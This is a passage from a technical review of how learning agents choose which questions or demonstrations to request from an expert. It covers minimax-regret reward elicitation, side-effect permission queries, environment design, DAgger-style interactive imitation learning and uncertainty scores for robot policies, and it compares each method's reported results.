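They tested both rules on 20 random tasks, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The visit-weighted rule brought maximum regret to zero in fewer than 100 queries on average, leaving 67.8% of the original uncertainty, measured as the total width of the gaps. The largest-gap rule cut the uncertainty to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. With the visit-weighted rule, the learner asked nothing about most rewards and up to eight questions about a few. Each question halves a gap, so eight shrink it to 1/256 of its original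 width. The learner had a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 queries and needed the rest to prove that it was good.

A second task was to share three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed. Each answer took a lot of computation because a server had to run an optimisation and a simulation to calculate the value it got from an allocation. The weighted rule brought regret close to zero after 200 queries, which covered an average of 106.5 of the 900 state-action pairs, or 12%. When Regan and Boutilier paired the same weighting with maximin policies, the learner queried 68% of the pairs.

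The 12% figure makes the result look slightly better than it is. In this task, all 900 rewards come from 24 server utilities (two servers, three levels of demand and zero to three units each) and the costs of moving resources. A learner that asked about the utilities directly would have had far fewer unknowns. The random tasks have no such structure, so they are better evidence that a learner can find an optimal policy while knowing little about the reward.

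Both experiments assume that every answer is correct. A learner that keeps a set of possible reward functions can't recover from a wrong answer as one with a posterior can, because it has already removed the true reward function from the set. If the mud is harmless and the expert wrongly says that it carries a penalty of at least 2.5, the learner reports a maximum regret of zero and loses 1.71 on every run from the south. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work.

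The method also depends on prior assumptions, because the designer has to choose the initial limits. If the designer allows the penalty for mud to be as high as 100, the maximum regret of crossing rises from 3.29 to 98.29, and the minimax policy crosses less than 2% of the time.

### What a small regret does not tell the learner

A regret bound applies to one task with one set of possible policies. Suppose the learner knows that the penalty for crossing the mud is between 2.5 and 5, and an obstacle then lengthens the dry route from four moves to eight. Going round is now worth 4.78, and crossing is worth between 4 and 6.5. The maximum regret was zero before the change, but now either route could be better, and going round could have a regret as high as 1.72.

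*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) therefore aims to learn the weights themselves. Its appendix shows that minimax regret can serve this purpose too, if the learner computes it over every possible direction of the weights instead of over the policies available in one task. When the true weights $u$ and the estimate $\hat{u}$ both have length one, the regret is

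$$1 - u \cdot \hat{u} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - \hat{u} \rVert^2,$$

so a regret below ε²/2 puts the estimate within ε of the truth. This demands much more of the expert than a good policy for one task does. The paper also notes that the standard minimax-regret method gives a bound on regret once the answers are in, but no advance limit on how many questions it will take to reach a given bound.

### Comparing two paths

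A person may find it easier to choose between two paths than to judge a number. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, choose the pair of paths to show. Each path has a cost, which is a weighted sum of its features, and the user's weights are unknown. If path $P$ is the best one for weights $w^P$, its regret under other weights $w^Q$ is a ratio:

$$r(w^P, w^Q) = \frac{c(P, w^Q)}{c^*(w^Q)}$$

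The numerator is the cost of $P$ under $w^Q$, and the denominator is the lowest cost of any path under $w^Q$. The ratio stays the same if all the weights double, so there is no need to fix their scale. The learner shows the user the two paths with the largest sum of regrets, $r(w^P, w^Q) + r(w^Q, w^P)$. Each path is the best choice under weights that still fit the user's answers, but would be a bad choice if the other path's weights were correct.

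The learner would ask the user to compare two routes from the south cell of the mud grid, one through the mud and one around it. A reliable answer reveals whether the mud's penalty is above or below 1.71, the value at which the best route changes. The bound query splits the range at 2.5 instead, and if the penalty is below 2.5, the learner has to ask again.

To handle users who make mistakes, Wilde and colleagues multiply the sum of regrets by the posterior probabilities of both sets of weights. The score then depends again on a prior and a model of the user, and a severe but improbable loss no longer dominates it.

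They compared this rule with one that seeks the most information about the weights, using simulated users and 200 repetitions of each task. In a driving task with four features, the regret rule was faster from the second question to the eighth, but the two rules were about level by the tenth. With more driving features, the regret rule's typical error was close to zero after eight questions, while the information rule had improved little since the sixth. The difference was largest in a task where a robot crossed a building with 18 areas that the user had marked as desirable or undesirable. Nearly all runs with the regret rule found the best path within five questions, although both rules estimated the weights equally badly.

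The regret rule's questions were also easier for the simulated user, which answered 94% of them correctly in the first driving task, compared with 84% under the information rule. This result was likely because the simulated user is modeled to err less when two paths differ more in cost, and the regret rule favors pairs with large differences. No one has yet shown that real people find the questions easier, and Wilde and colleagues call for a user study.

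They also checked whether a good result in one scenario predicted good results in others. Low regret carried over to new scenarios in the first driving task, where the same features still mattered. The extra cost of the learned path had a correlation of 0.92 with its extra cost in new scenarios, compared with only 0.28 for the error in the weights. In the building task, neither measure predicted results for new routes, because each weight belonged to one area and a robot with a new destination crosses different areas.

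### Asking permission for side effects

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies a robot that knows its goal but not what it is allowed to disturb. The robot has to switch something off in another room. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and others involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot treats everything it has not asked about as forbidden. It may ask the user one question, about at most $k$ features of the room.

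The robot first identifies the relevant features. It plans the best route with nothing forbidden, notes what that route would change, then forbids some of those changes and plans again, repeating until no new features appear. In the example, this leaves the carpet, two boxes and one door. It excludes a third box and another door because none of the best routes would change them.

To see how the robot chooses among the four, suppose $k$ is 2 and the routes take the following times:

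| Route | Permission needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Over the carpet | carpet | 10 seconds |
| Past the first box | first box, door | 12 seconds |
| Past the second box | second box, door | 13 seconds |
| Round both boxes | door | 15 seconds |
| The long way | none | 20 seconds |

Regret here is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different question. For each pair of features it could ask about, the robot finds the permissions that make this regret largest. If it asks about the carpet and the door, the worst case is that the user forbids the carpet but would have allowed the first box. The robot then takes 15 seconds when it could have taken 12, a regret of 3. If it asks about the first box and the door, the user might have allowed the carpet, and the regret is 10. No pair has a lower maximum regret than the carpet and the door.

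Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, over 1,500 trials. The algorithm always found a question with the smallest maximum regret, and took far less time than an exhaustive search. A greedy method that adds features one chain at a time did nearly as well when $k$ was small, and fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four of the ten relevant features. The choice of features hardly mattered when the robot could ask about nearly all of them.

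This setting is safer than the others because a badly chosen question cannot make the robot do harm. At worst, the robot stays on a slower route already known to be acceptable. But this protection covers only the features on the designer's list. A maximum regret of zero is also a weaker guarantee here than it is for Regan and Boutilier. It shows that no other question of the same size would have been better, but a much faster route that needs three permissions may still exist.

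### Choosing the environment in which the expert acts

A learner may also be able to change the task's surroundings and watch what the expert does. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment where the learner's current knowledge of the reward should serve it worst. For each environment $T$, they find the policy with the smallest expected loss over the posterior, then pick the environment where even this policy has a large loss:

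$$\max_{T} \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_{R,T} - V^\pi_{R,T}\big]$$

The criterion takes the worst case over environments but an average over reward functions, so it needs a posterior over reward functions and can give too little weight to a rare disaster. If its value is zero, the average reward function produces an optimal policy in every available environment.

In the maze experiment, the expert walks to the nearest of three goals and avoids lava. If the maze never changes, the expert visits the same goal every time and the learner never finds the other two. When the learner could move the walls, it found all three goals after three mazes, with two runs in each. Randomly placed walls did not achieve this, and sometimes cut the expert off from every goal. The regret criterion tends to avoid such mazes, because a policy's regret is small when no other policy can do much better.

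The results were less consistent in four tasks with continuous movement, the last three of which use simulated bodies that have to move forward. Each learner saw 50 expert runs. The table shows how well the learned reward worked in unseen variations of each task, on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the expert.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
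|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing the environments helped in the maze and in Swimmer. In the other two tasks, randomly varied environments worked at least as well, so most of the benefit there came from seeing the expert in several environments. In Swimmer, behaviour cloning from a single environment scored 130, higher than the expert and every learner that inferred a reward.

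### Information gain as a bound on loss

Kleine Buening and colleagues give no guarantee on how many demonstrations their method needs, and each choice requires many rounds of planning. Villin and colleagues later addressed both problems with a rule based on information gain. Here information gain and policy loss lead to the same choice, although the previous section treated them as competing criteria.

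For an environment $P$, let the matrix $H_P$ measure how strongly the expert's behaviour there responds to small changes in the reward weights. Let $H$ be the sum of these matrices over the demonstrations so far. The information gain of $P$ is

$$g(P) = \max_v \frac{v^\top H_P\, v}{v^\top H\, v},$$

where $v$ is a direction in which the weights could change, among those that at least one available environment can reveal. The top is large if the direction matters in $P$, and the bottom is small if past demonstrations say little about it. A learner that is badly informed about something that matters in $P$ can lose a lot there. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in $P$ is at most about $g(P)$ times a factor that is the same for every environment. The environment with the largest information gain is therefore also the one with the largest bound on loss. (Their experiments use a variant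 of $g$ that takes all directions into account instead of only the largest.)

The proof requires a warm-up in which the learner goes through the environments in turn until its reward estimate is accurate enough to calculate $g$. After that, the bound on the worst loss shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that depends on the number of unknown reward weights, not the number of environments.

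In a test with 100 small mazes, a learner that cycled through them reached a certain worst-case loss after 100 demonstrations. The information rule without its warm-up reached the same loss after 20. The proof covers only the version with the warm-up, which needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up.

Villin and colleagues also tested the learned rewards in 1,000 environments the learner had never seen. The table shows the worst-case loss, multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations in each of two sets of ten training environments. In the first set, the environments all differed from one another to a similar degree. In the second, some were nearly interchangeable and others were unlike the rest.

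| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Information gain, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Careful selection helps mainly in the uneven set, where a learner that takes each environment in turn wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. In the even set, the choice of the next environment hardly matters, and the earlier regret-based method did slightly worse than taking the environments in turn.

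The information rule often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. With nothing to gain, the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed the learner that all the cells within reach were equally good. Kleine Buening and colleagues had considered such mazes useless, and they may well be useless with human experts, who would probably stop and complain rather than wander. Villin and colleagues ran all their experiments with simulated experts in small tasks with linear rewards.

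### The loss that no query can remove

Suppose every layout the learner can offer the expert has a wall around the mud. The expert never touches the mud, so even a thousand demonstrations would not show the penalty for crossing it. If the robot then has to work in a layout without the wall, it may lose 1.71 by going round the mud or 3.29 by crossing it.

In Villin and colleagues' bound for a new environment, one term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. Another depends on how much behaviour in the new environment is affected by parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. Only adding a different kind of environment to the set can reduce this second term, however well the learner chooses its queries. More demonstrations also cannot remove the error that comes from a wrong model of the expert. If the learner has the wrong value of β, the bound on that error grows with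 the square of the mismatch, so it is four times as large when β is wrong by 20% as when it is wrong by 10%.

When the expert cannot supply the missing evidence, the learner can at least calculate what its ignorance might cost. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend minimax regret to any use of a reward. The learner has to choose an output $x$, which could be a policy for a new environment or an estimate of how much someone prefers one policy to another. If $L(R, x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ when the true reward is $R$, the learner picks the $x$ with the smallest worst-case loss. That loss,

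$$\min_x \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} L(R, x),$$

is what Lazzati and Metelli call the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for that use. If it is too high, the learner needs more feedback. The same answers can be informative enough for one use and not for another.

In their example, a simulated user, Alice, places different values on three objects along a road. The learner has one demonstration and five comparisons, and must estimate how much more Alice values a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The reward functions that fit her answers put the difference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The learner reports the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Most existing methods pick one reward function that fits and treat it as the truth, so their error could be as large as 1.64.

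The true difference was 0.39, so the midpoint was a good estimate. But the range includes zero, so we cannot tell from Alice's six answers which policy she prefers. If she cannot answer any more questions, the designer has to settle for something weaker than a worst-case guarantee, such as a high quantile of the loss under a prior they are willing to defend.

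## Choosing queries when no reward is inferred

Every rule so far needs candidate reward functions and a way to plan for them. A learner that only copies the expert's actions has neither, so it cannot compute a policy loss. It can still measure how often its action differs from the expert's. Whether that is a useful guide depends on which states the learner measures it in, because a wrong action in one state changes which states come next.

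### How small errors compound

A cloned policy that picks the wrong action in 1% of the states the expert visits can make many more than one mistake in a 100-step task. The first mistake can put the learner in a state the expert never visited, where its error rate could be anything.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on a cloned policy's loss. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the policy's total loss over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the policy's error rate on the states the expert visits. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of later steps each mistake can affect. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 100, which guarantees nothing because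 no policy's total loss can exceed 100.

Quadratic growth does occur. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence and uses each prediction as input for the next. Its expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2},$$

which comes to about 29 in 100 steps instead of one.

In many tasks, mistakes are easier to correct. For example, a driver who drifts a little can steer back. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that if a policy has error rate $\varepsilon$ *in the states it reaches itself*, its total loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$ higher than the expert's. They prove this by comparing a run in which the learner controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest with a run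 in which the expert takes over one step earlier. The runs differ only in who chooses the action at step $t$, and a wrong choice by the learner adds at most $u$ to the loss. Adding these differences over all $T$ steps gives the bound.

This is the same sum of immediate losses that Bajgar and colleagues use, with the expert in place of the optimal policy. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small however long the task lasts. If a single mistake is fatal, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before.

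### DAgger

The $uT\varepsilon$ bound gives the learner a reason to ask about the states that it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on some expert runs.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.
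5. After the last round, keep whichever policy did best in validation.

Suppose the expert's runs in the mud grid all start in the west cell, go up, and then turn right to the goal. A cloned policy that goes down instead reaches the south-west cell, where it has no example to follow. DAgger records that state, and the expert supplies the correct move from there. The designer can let the expert choose some moves in early rounds so that a poor first policy does not fill the data with irrelevant mistakes. In practice, using the expert's moves only in the first round often worked best.

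After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies has a cost no higher than the expert's cost plus $uT\varepsilon_N$ and a constant. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy in the learner's class achieves over all the states the successive policies visited. This error rate stays high if no policy in the class can match the expert in all of those states.

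This guarantee depends on how much harm a mistake does, but DAgger doesn't use that to choose its queries. It queries the expert about every state it visits, including those where a wrong action wouldn't matter. Even one 100-step run in each of 100 rounds requires 10,000 answers, far too many for most human experts.

### Questions about a bicycle that is already falling

Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012) explain in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* why ordinary active learning wastes questions in imitation learning. To reduce the number of questions, an active learner normally asks about the examples whose labels are most uncertain, choosing from a large pool of unlabelled examples that resemble those it will meet in use. In imitation learning, that pool would consist of the states that a competent policy visits, and the learner cannot collect those without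 asking the expert for every move.

If the learner chooses from all possible states instead, it asks about many that do not matter. The paper's example is a bicycle that has tipped too far to recover. The learner is very uncertain what to do there, but no action can prevent the crash, and a competent rider would not have got there. The action-entropy rule kept querying the jail cell for much the same reason.

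In each round, RAIL (Reduction-based Active Imitation Learning) runs the latest learned policy in a simulator. An ordinary active learner then chooses which of the states reached to ask the expert about and trains a new policy. The simulator needs no reward, and running it takes none of the expert's time.

This works even if the first policy is arbitrary and visits the wrong states, because every policy starts from the same initial states, so the learner learns the first move in the first round. The second round then has suitable states for learning the second move, and so on. Each round lowers the probability of reproducing the expert's run by at most $T\varepsilon$, so after $T$ rounds the learner reproduces the whole run with probability at least $1 - T^2\varepsilon$. A run that departs from the expert's can lose at most $T$ in reward, so the loss relative to the expert is at most $T^3\varepsilon$.

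That is worse than the $T^2\varepsilon$ of plain cloning, but RAIL can reach a small ε with far fewer labels. When some policy in the class matches the expert exactly, a passive learner needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε. An active learner can often manage with log(1/ε). Leaving out constants, a learner that wants to lose at most 1 over 100 steps needs about a million labels by the passive route and 1,400 with RAIL. (The published comparison has a logarithm in the passive figure too, but that contradicts the formula it comes from.)

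The practical version, RAIL-DW, queries the expert about one state at a time. It trains five policies on resampled versions of the data, runs each in the simulator and pools the states they visit. It scores each state by multiplying how much the five policies disagree there by how densely the pooled states cluster around it. The density term steers queries away from states that the policies reach only by rare accident.

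In cart-pole, a standard simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, RAIL-DW reached optimal performance after 30 to 35 queries, averaged over 30 starting states. A passive learner that queried every state along the expert's path in order needed about 100 queries to get close. Querying the most uncertain of all possible states worked poorly because many of the queries were about fallen poles and carts that had left the track. RAIL without density weighting also did worse than RAIL-DW in cart-pole, and it did very badly in a simulated bicycle task.

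Under another rule, the learner asked the expert whenever its confidence fell below an automatically adjusted threshold. It learned quickly in cart-pole, but then became confident too soon and stopped asking before its policy was good. Judah and colleagues tried several adjustments and found none that worked in all four of their test domains.

Density serves the same purpose as the visit weights in PAC-EIG, but RAIL-DW has no term for how harmful a mistake would be. It gives two states the same score if they are equally common and the five policies disagree equally in both, even when a wrong action is harmless in one and fatal in the other.

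### Disagreement, novelty and the chance of failure

On a physical robot, a query is often an intervention. The robot stops, a person takes control for a while, and the person's actions become training data. The robot therefore needs a score it can compute at every step to decide when to hand over control.

SafeDAgger predicts how far the robot's action is from the expert's, and calls the expert if the predicted gap is large. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, object that the same gap can be harmless in one place and serious in another. A gripper can deviate a long way while crossing open space without consequences, but a small deviation can ruin a grasp. In the mud grid, the robot loses nothing by going right round the mud when the expert would go left, even though they disagree completely.

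EnsembleDAgger trains several policies on the expert's data and calls the expert when the policies' proposed actions vary. The policies tend to agree near their training examples and disagree elsewhere, so the variance measures how unfamiliar a state is. The method misses familiar states where a small error can cause harm, such as the last few centimetres as a robot brings a spoon to someone's mouth. It also misses any mistake that all the policies share.

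ThriftyDAgger keeps the novelty test and adds an estimate of the robot's chance of failure. (Brown, who designed ActiveVaR, is one of its developers.) The robot has no detailed reward function, but it can recognise when it has completed the task. From recorded steps it learns a function $\hat Q(s,a)$, which estimates the discounted probability of success if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its own policy. The training target is 1 in a goal state. In any other state it is γ times the estimate for the next state. The risk is

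$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat Q(s,a).$$

Of these scores, risk is the closest to policy loss, because completing the task works as a simple reward. But because of discounting, risk rises with the distance to the goal as well as with the chance of failure. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 50 steps has a risk of 0.39, while a robot that is ten steps from the goal and has a 30% chance of failing has a slightly lower risk of 0.37.

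Risk also measures how badly the robot will do, whereas policy loss measures how much better it could have done. Once a fall is unavoidable, the risk is 1 and the policy loss is zero, so a robot that queries based on risk would ask for help when nobody can prevent the fall. A risk test is useful only if it triggers while a person can still prevent the failure.

Earlier methods needed careful tuning of their thresholds. With ThriftyDAgger, the supervisor states a budget instead, as the share of steps at which the robot may ask for help. For a budget of 1%, the robot sets each threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores in the states it has already visited. Either test can trigger a request, so together they flag between 1% and 2% of those states, depending on how much they overlap. The procedure is as follows:

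1. Clone the expert's demonstrations, run the resulting policy to collect states, fit the risk function and set the thresholds.
2. While the robot is in control, hand over to the person if novelty or risk exceeds its threshold.
3. While the person is in control, hand back once the robot's proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median for past states.
4. After each run, retrain the policy on the person's actions and the risk function on all the recorded steps.

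The stricter condition for handing back makes interventions longer and less frequent. Hoque and colleagues model the burden on the supervisor as

$$B = C\,(L + I),$$

where $C$ is the number of interventions, $L$ is the time lost in switching attention to the robot and back, and $I$ is the number of actions in each intervention. If switching takes as long as 20 actions, ten interventions of five actions cost 250 steps of the person's time, and two interventions of 25 actions cost only 90.

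In 2021, Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated peg-insertion task and on a physical robot that routed a cable. When the robot could also call for help after training, it succeeded every time in both tasks, though this success rate includes the person's help. They also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. With this method, the people performed 58% better on their own task than with the next best algorithm, and the robots performed 80% better on theirs.

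### When the expert is unsure too

DAgger and RAIL assume the expert always gives the right answer, but in *selective sampling* the expert's answers are partly random. States arrive one at a time, and the learner decides in each whether to ask the expert. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) bases this decision on the *margin*, the gap in probability between the expert's most likely and second most likely actions. In the south cell of the mud grid, with harmless mud, the softmax expert crosses 73% of the time and goes left and right 13% of the time each, so the margin is 0.60.

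Their algorithm, SAGE, keeps a current model $f_t$ of the expert. In state $x$, it works out the largest difference $\Delta_t(x)$ between this model and any other in the class that still fits the past answers. It asks the expert if

$$\text{Margin}(f_t(x)) \le 2\gamma\,\Delta_t(x),$$

where γ is now a constant that limits how fast the expert's probabilities change with the model's output, not a discount factor. The condition holds whenever some plausible model would put a different action first. A learner that is sure of the best action but not of its exact probability does not ask, so SAGE avoids the mistake that policy entropy can make about known actions with unknown margins.

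Let $T_\varepsilon$ be the number of rounds, out of $T$, in which the expert's true margin is at most ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$\text{regret} \le \min_\varepsilon\Big(\varepsilon\,T_\varepsilon + \frac{\rho}{\varepsilon}\Big), \qquad \text{queries} \le \min_\varepsilon\Big(T_\varepsilon + \frac{\rho\,d}{\varepsilon^2}\Big).$$

The regret here is the number of extra wrong predictions compared with always choosing the expert's most likely action. ρ measures how hard the expert's behaviour is to fit, and $d$ is the *eluder dimension*, roughly the number of times a learner that has fitted all the earlier states can still be wrong about a new one. Sekhari and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the number of queries needed to keep the regret this low must depend on some quantity like $d$.

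If the expert's margin always exceeds 0.2, $T_\varepsilon$ is zero at ε = 0.2, and a learner that runs ten times as long needs hardly any more queries. Halving the margin doubles the regret bound and quadruples the query bound.

SAGE's weak point is near-ties between actions. If the mud carries a penalty, the expert in the south goes left or right equally often, so the margin is zero. SAGE would then keep querying the expert on every visit, even though both actions are right. Because its score contains no rewards, it cannot tell whether the expert hesitates because the choice doesn't matter or because it is hard.

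RAVIOLI, the version for imitation learning, also decides at each step of a run whether to query the expert. Its bounds count near-ties only in states that the expert would visit when acting without noise, not in other states the learner reaches. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that, with a noisy expert, a learner limited to recorded demonstrations can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This exponential growth is a stronger reason to query the expert than compounding errors, which make the loss grow only with the square of the length. In cart-pole, RAVIOLI matched the performance of learners that queried at every step, with far fewer queries.

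### Does uncertainty predict failure in large robot policies?

Many robot policies are now *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They have at least hundreds of millions of parameters, and the expert often has to answer a query with a whole new demonstration. Most query rules for these models measure some kind of uncertainty, on the assumption that an uncertain policy is likely to fail.

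In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) study policies that turn random noise into a movement in small steps, each given by a learned velocity. They fine-tune two copies of a policy on the same data in different orders. Following the path of one copy, they add up the squared differences between the two velocities, with more weight on later steps. They call this total velocity-field disagreement (VFD) and prove that, for exact velocities, it equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two copies' distributions over movements.

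They tested it on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated household tasks. Tasks with higher disagreement tended to have lower success, with a rank correlation of 0.71 for SmolVLA, the smallest of three large policies, and 0.53 and 0.44 for the other two. They also used the score as a failure alarm during execution, in simulation and on a real robot. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it flagged and the share of successes it didn't flag, was 72%, versus 64% for the best alternative. It raised no alarm on 81% of successes, which implies it caught only about 63% of failures.

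*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the correlation test with SmolVLA and found a simpler explanation for the result. The number of training demonstrations for each task correlated with success at 0.82, compared with 0.75 for VFD. At the start of the experiment, the robot had demonstrations for only three of the ten tasks and almost always failed the other seven. A score can therefore do well in this test just by distinguishing new tasks from those with demonstrations.

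Keller and colleagues also proposed a score that takes less computation and needs only one policy. It measures how far the policy's internal representation of a situation is from its representations of the training demonstrations. One version had a correlation of 0.77 with success and took about one minute of GPU time per round of learning, compared with 44 minutes for VFD.

Predicting which starting positions will fail within a single task is much harder. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance. After ten rounds of new demonstrations, four of the leading scores reached only 0.54 to 0.61. This was partly due to the test, since 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs of the same starting position, which no score computed in advance could predict. When Keller and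 colleagues disturbed the robot's inputs, for example by rewording the instruction or blacking out a camera, the AUROC of the three scores they tested rose to between 0.75 and 0.79.

Even then, unfamiliar inputs were not always harmful. Mild image noise raised the score for the wrist camera without lowering the robot's success. One score detected almost perfectly both some disturbances that lowered success by less than 20 percentage points and others that made the robot fail completely.

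The benefit of asking also depends on who answers. Keller and colleagues handed uncertain cases to a second policy trained to cope with such disturbances. When the wrist camera was blacked out, the second policy succeeded in 50% of runs and the original in none. When the other camera was moved, both policies' performance fell about equally, so a handover gained little. When the target object was partly hidden, the second policy did 9 points worse than the original. The gain from a handover is the difference between the helper's success rate and the robot's own, and the robot's uncertainty contains no information about the helper. Policy loss includes this comparison, with the best possible policy as the helper.

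### Do chosen demonstrations beat random ones?

Römer and colleagues also used VFD to choose demonstrations, in a method called SAVE. In each round, SAVE scores every available starting situation and draws tasks at random, favouring those with a high average score. For each task drawn, it requests a demonstration from the most uncertain starting situation. The policy then trains on a mixture of old and new data. The table shows success rates after training. The SmolVLA row comes from the repeat by Keller and colleagues.

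| Task and policy | Random demonstrations | Chosen with VFD |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T (pushing a block), small policy | 46.3% | 59.3% |
| LIBERO-Long, SmolVLA | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| LIBERO-Long, X-VLA | 45.1% | 52.9% |
| LIBERO-Long, FastWAM | 64.8% | 74.8% |

On a real robot with three tasks and 150 new demonstrations, SAVE reached 47%, 8 to 25 points above random selection and two other rules.

Most of the gain from choosing queries by uncertainty comes from choosing the task. With SmolVLA, choosing tasks by uncertainty instead of uniformly added 11.1 points. Choosing the starting situation by uncertainty added only 3.4 points, which fits the weak predictions within tasks.

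In simulation, random selection was also at an avoidable disadvantage because the candidate pool included demonstrations the learner already had, so a request could return nothing new. In Keller and colleagues' runs, 75 random requests produced 46 new demonstrations on average, while 75 requests chosen by VFD produced 69. Selecting by their own scores always produced 75, and the policies trained on those demonstrations ended at 61.8% and 65.7%. Keller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of better choices from that of fewer repeats. Since they kept the original selection code, the same doubt applies to Römer and colleagues' LIBERO-Long results. A fairer baseline would draw at random from the demonstrations the learner does not yet have.

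A learner can choose where in a run the demonstration should begin, instead of choosing the task. In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) ran a policy called π₀-FAST on the same ten tasks and used a separate predictor to flag states where the policy seemed to need help. They reset the simulator to the first flagged state in each run and recorded an expert demonstration from there to the end of the task. For comparison, they collected the same number of demonstrations of the same tasks from the normal starting positions.

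Over 500 test runs, the policy trained on demonstrations from flagged states succeeded 72.4% of the time. The policy trained on demonstrations from the start succeeded 60.2% of the time, hardly better than the 59.8% before any new data. Collecting a demonstration from every flagged state, instead of only the first in each run, took more expert effort and gave a success rate of 68.4%, not significantly different from 72.4%.

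This is a large gain, but it does not show that uncertainty is a good way to choose states, because the comparison had no demonstrations from randomly chosen states in the middle of a run. The reasoning behind DAgger implies an advantage for any states that the policy reaches by itself, whether or not they were flagged.

The gain also depended on which training-data statistics the policy used to rescale its inputs and outputs. Karli and Fitzgerald had recomputed these for the enlarged data set. With the old statistics, the two kinds of demonstration gave 61.6% and 60.6%, which is not a significant difference.

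Training only on the chosen demonstrations can also make the policy worse. In a test that used the old statistics, a policy trained only on demonstrations from the first flagged states fell to 28.4% overall, and to 0.4% on the tasks those demonstrations were meant to improve. Demonstrations from difficult moments cover a narrow range of situations, so a policy trained on them alone performs worse in the rest. Mixing in the original data prevented this. DAgger also retrains on all the data it has collected.

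### Asking a question or asking for a demonstration

A robot may be uncertain because it does not know what the user wants, which a short answer can settle, or because it cannot do what the user wants, which calls for training. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a system that tries to distinguish these cases. The policy proposes ten possible movements, a learned simulator predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words. The same kind of model then estimates how likely each description is to match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option.

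Such models are often overconfident, so Yuan and colleagues calibrate the estimates on 80 scenarios in which they have marked the correct options. For each scenario, they note the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option, then set a threshold that 69 of the 80 scenarios meet. In use, the robot keeps every option that meets the threshold:

- If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
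- If several options remain, it asks the user to clarify the instruction.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control, and learns from the correction.

This technique, called *conformal prediction*, guarantees that the remaining options include all the correct ones at least 85% of the time. The guarantee holds only if new scenarios resemble the calibration set and the descriptions of the outcomes are accurate. It doesn't account for how bad a wrong option is, so spilling a drink and breaking a glass count as equal failures.

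The table shows the share of steps that needed human intervention. In the version called HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over at will.

| Task | Calibrated choice | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Inserting a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 6% | 20% | 27% |

EnsembleDAgger responds to variation between possible movements, even when they all lead to a good result. The calibrated system avoids this by comparing outcomes. However, Yuan and colleagues counted a clarifying question as a single step of intervention. Hoque and colleagues' measure also includes the time the person loses in turning to the robot and back, so the real saving in effort is probably smaller than reported.

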